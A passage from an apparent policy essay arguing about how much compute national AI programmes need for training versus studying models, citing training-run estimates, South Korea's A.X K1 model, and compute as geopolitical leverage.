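Others reply that scale decides who can take part in frontier research. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, calls control over compute the central factor concentrating power in AI. Pilz and colleagues add that academics can rarely afford to rent more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, so they have to work with smaller models. They cite an estimate that the academic share of large-scale models fell from about 65 percent in 2012 to 10 percent in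 2023. Because companies publish less, governments may also know less about what the leading models can do.

The reply is largely right about training. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 47 million H100e-hours, which would occupy all of Isambard-AI for a year or the chips in South Korea's first purchase for about ten weeks. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would occupy Isambard-AI for nine years or the Korean chips for 21 months. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest run in two years' time could use around 2.5 million H100e, nearly 90 times South Korea's first purchase.

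A national programme can still produce a useful model with far less compute. According to CNAS, SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a Korean model with 519 billion parameters, in about 73 days on at most 1,536 H200s. The company had government support but used its own chips. The training took at most 2.7 million H100e-hours, a seventeenth of the run above. Anyone may download the model and use it commercially. A frontier lab's budget is the wrong benchmark for a programme that aims to build a capable model in the national language.

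Some writers value compute as leverage. Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI chips. This works only if the host can control the chips, and Richardson and colleagues' 48 percent figure suggests that it often can't. University of Oxford researchers told the British Parliament in 2026 that the country hosts significant AI infrastructure but doesn't fully control enough of it.

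Studying frontier models takes far fewer chips than training them. A single server with eight H200s can hold DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest models with published weights, so Isambard-AI has room to run and modify many copies. Outside researchers don't have the weights of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, so more chips would not help them. They need the developer's permission or a law that requires access.
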